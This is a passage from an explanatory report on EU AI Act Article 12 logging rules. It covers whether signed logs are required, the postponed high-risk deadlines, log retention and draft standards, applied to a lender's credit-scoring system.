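Other sellers describe the law more accurately. Materios' *EU AI Act Article 12. Plain English* (2026), a guide from a company that anchors logs on a blockchain, says that Article 12 doesn't specify a medium. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of a log-signing tool, says that the words "tamper-proof" don't appear. It also argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed, which goes too far because an auditor can still compare an unsigned log with bank records or another company's files. When no such record exists, a signature makes the log more useful.

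*The EU AI Act Doesn't Mandate Cryptographic Logs* makes a more careful case for signing, arguing that the Act's rules on cybersecurity (Article 15) and preserving evidence (Article 73) create indirect pressure for tamper-evident records. That may persuade a cautious company to sign as a way of managing legal risk, but it doesn't establish a duty to do so.

EmpowerID's deadline of 2 August 2026 is also out of date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the requirements for high-risk systems without changing Article 12's wording. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

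National Law Review includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the December 2027 date would probably apply to the lender's scoring system. For a system already in service by then, the rules generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The email search and the manufacturer's reimbursement would not normally count as high-risk.

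A lender covered by the rules must keep its logs for at least six months, according to Help Net Security, and sometimes longer under other laws. An applicant may complain later than that, so the lender may want to keep the receipt, the proof and the original data for as long as she can bring a claim, though privacy law may limit how long it can keep her personal data.

Technical standards may eventually give companies more detailed guidance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that regulators presume a high-risk system complies if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. Only one such standard had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Two standards relevant to logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, were still drafts in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). An earlier draft of the ISO standard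 required systems to log relevant events in a way that supports traceability, according to a summary by VDE, a German technical association.

The *Compliance Receipts Profile* (2026) is more specific about cryptography and proposes extra requirements for Acta receipts with the EU and Colorado AI laws in mind. It is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF, so companies have no legal duty to follow it. A lender that already has to keep logs can sign them at little extra cost, and the best reason to do so is that a customer or a court may later question the logs.
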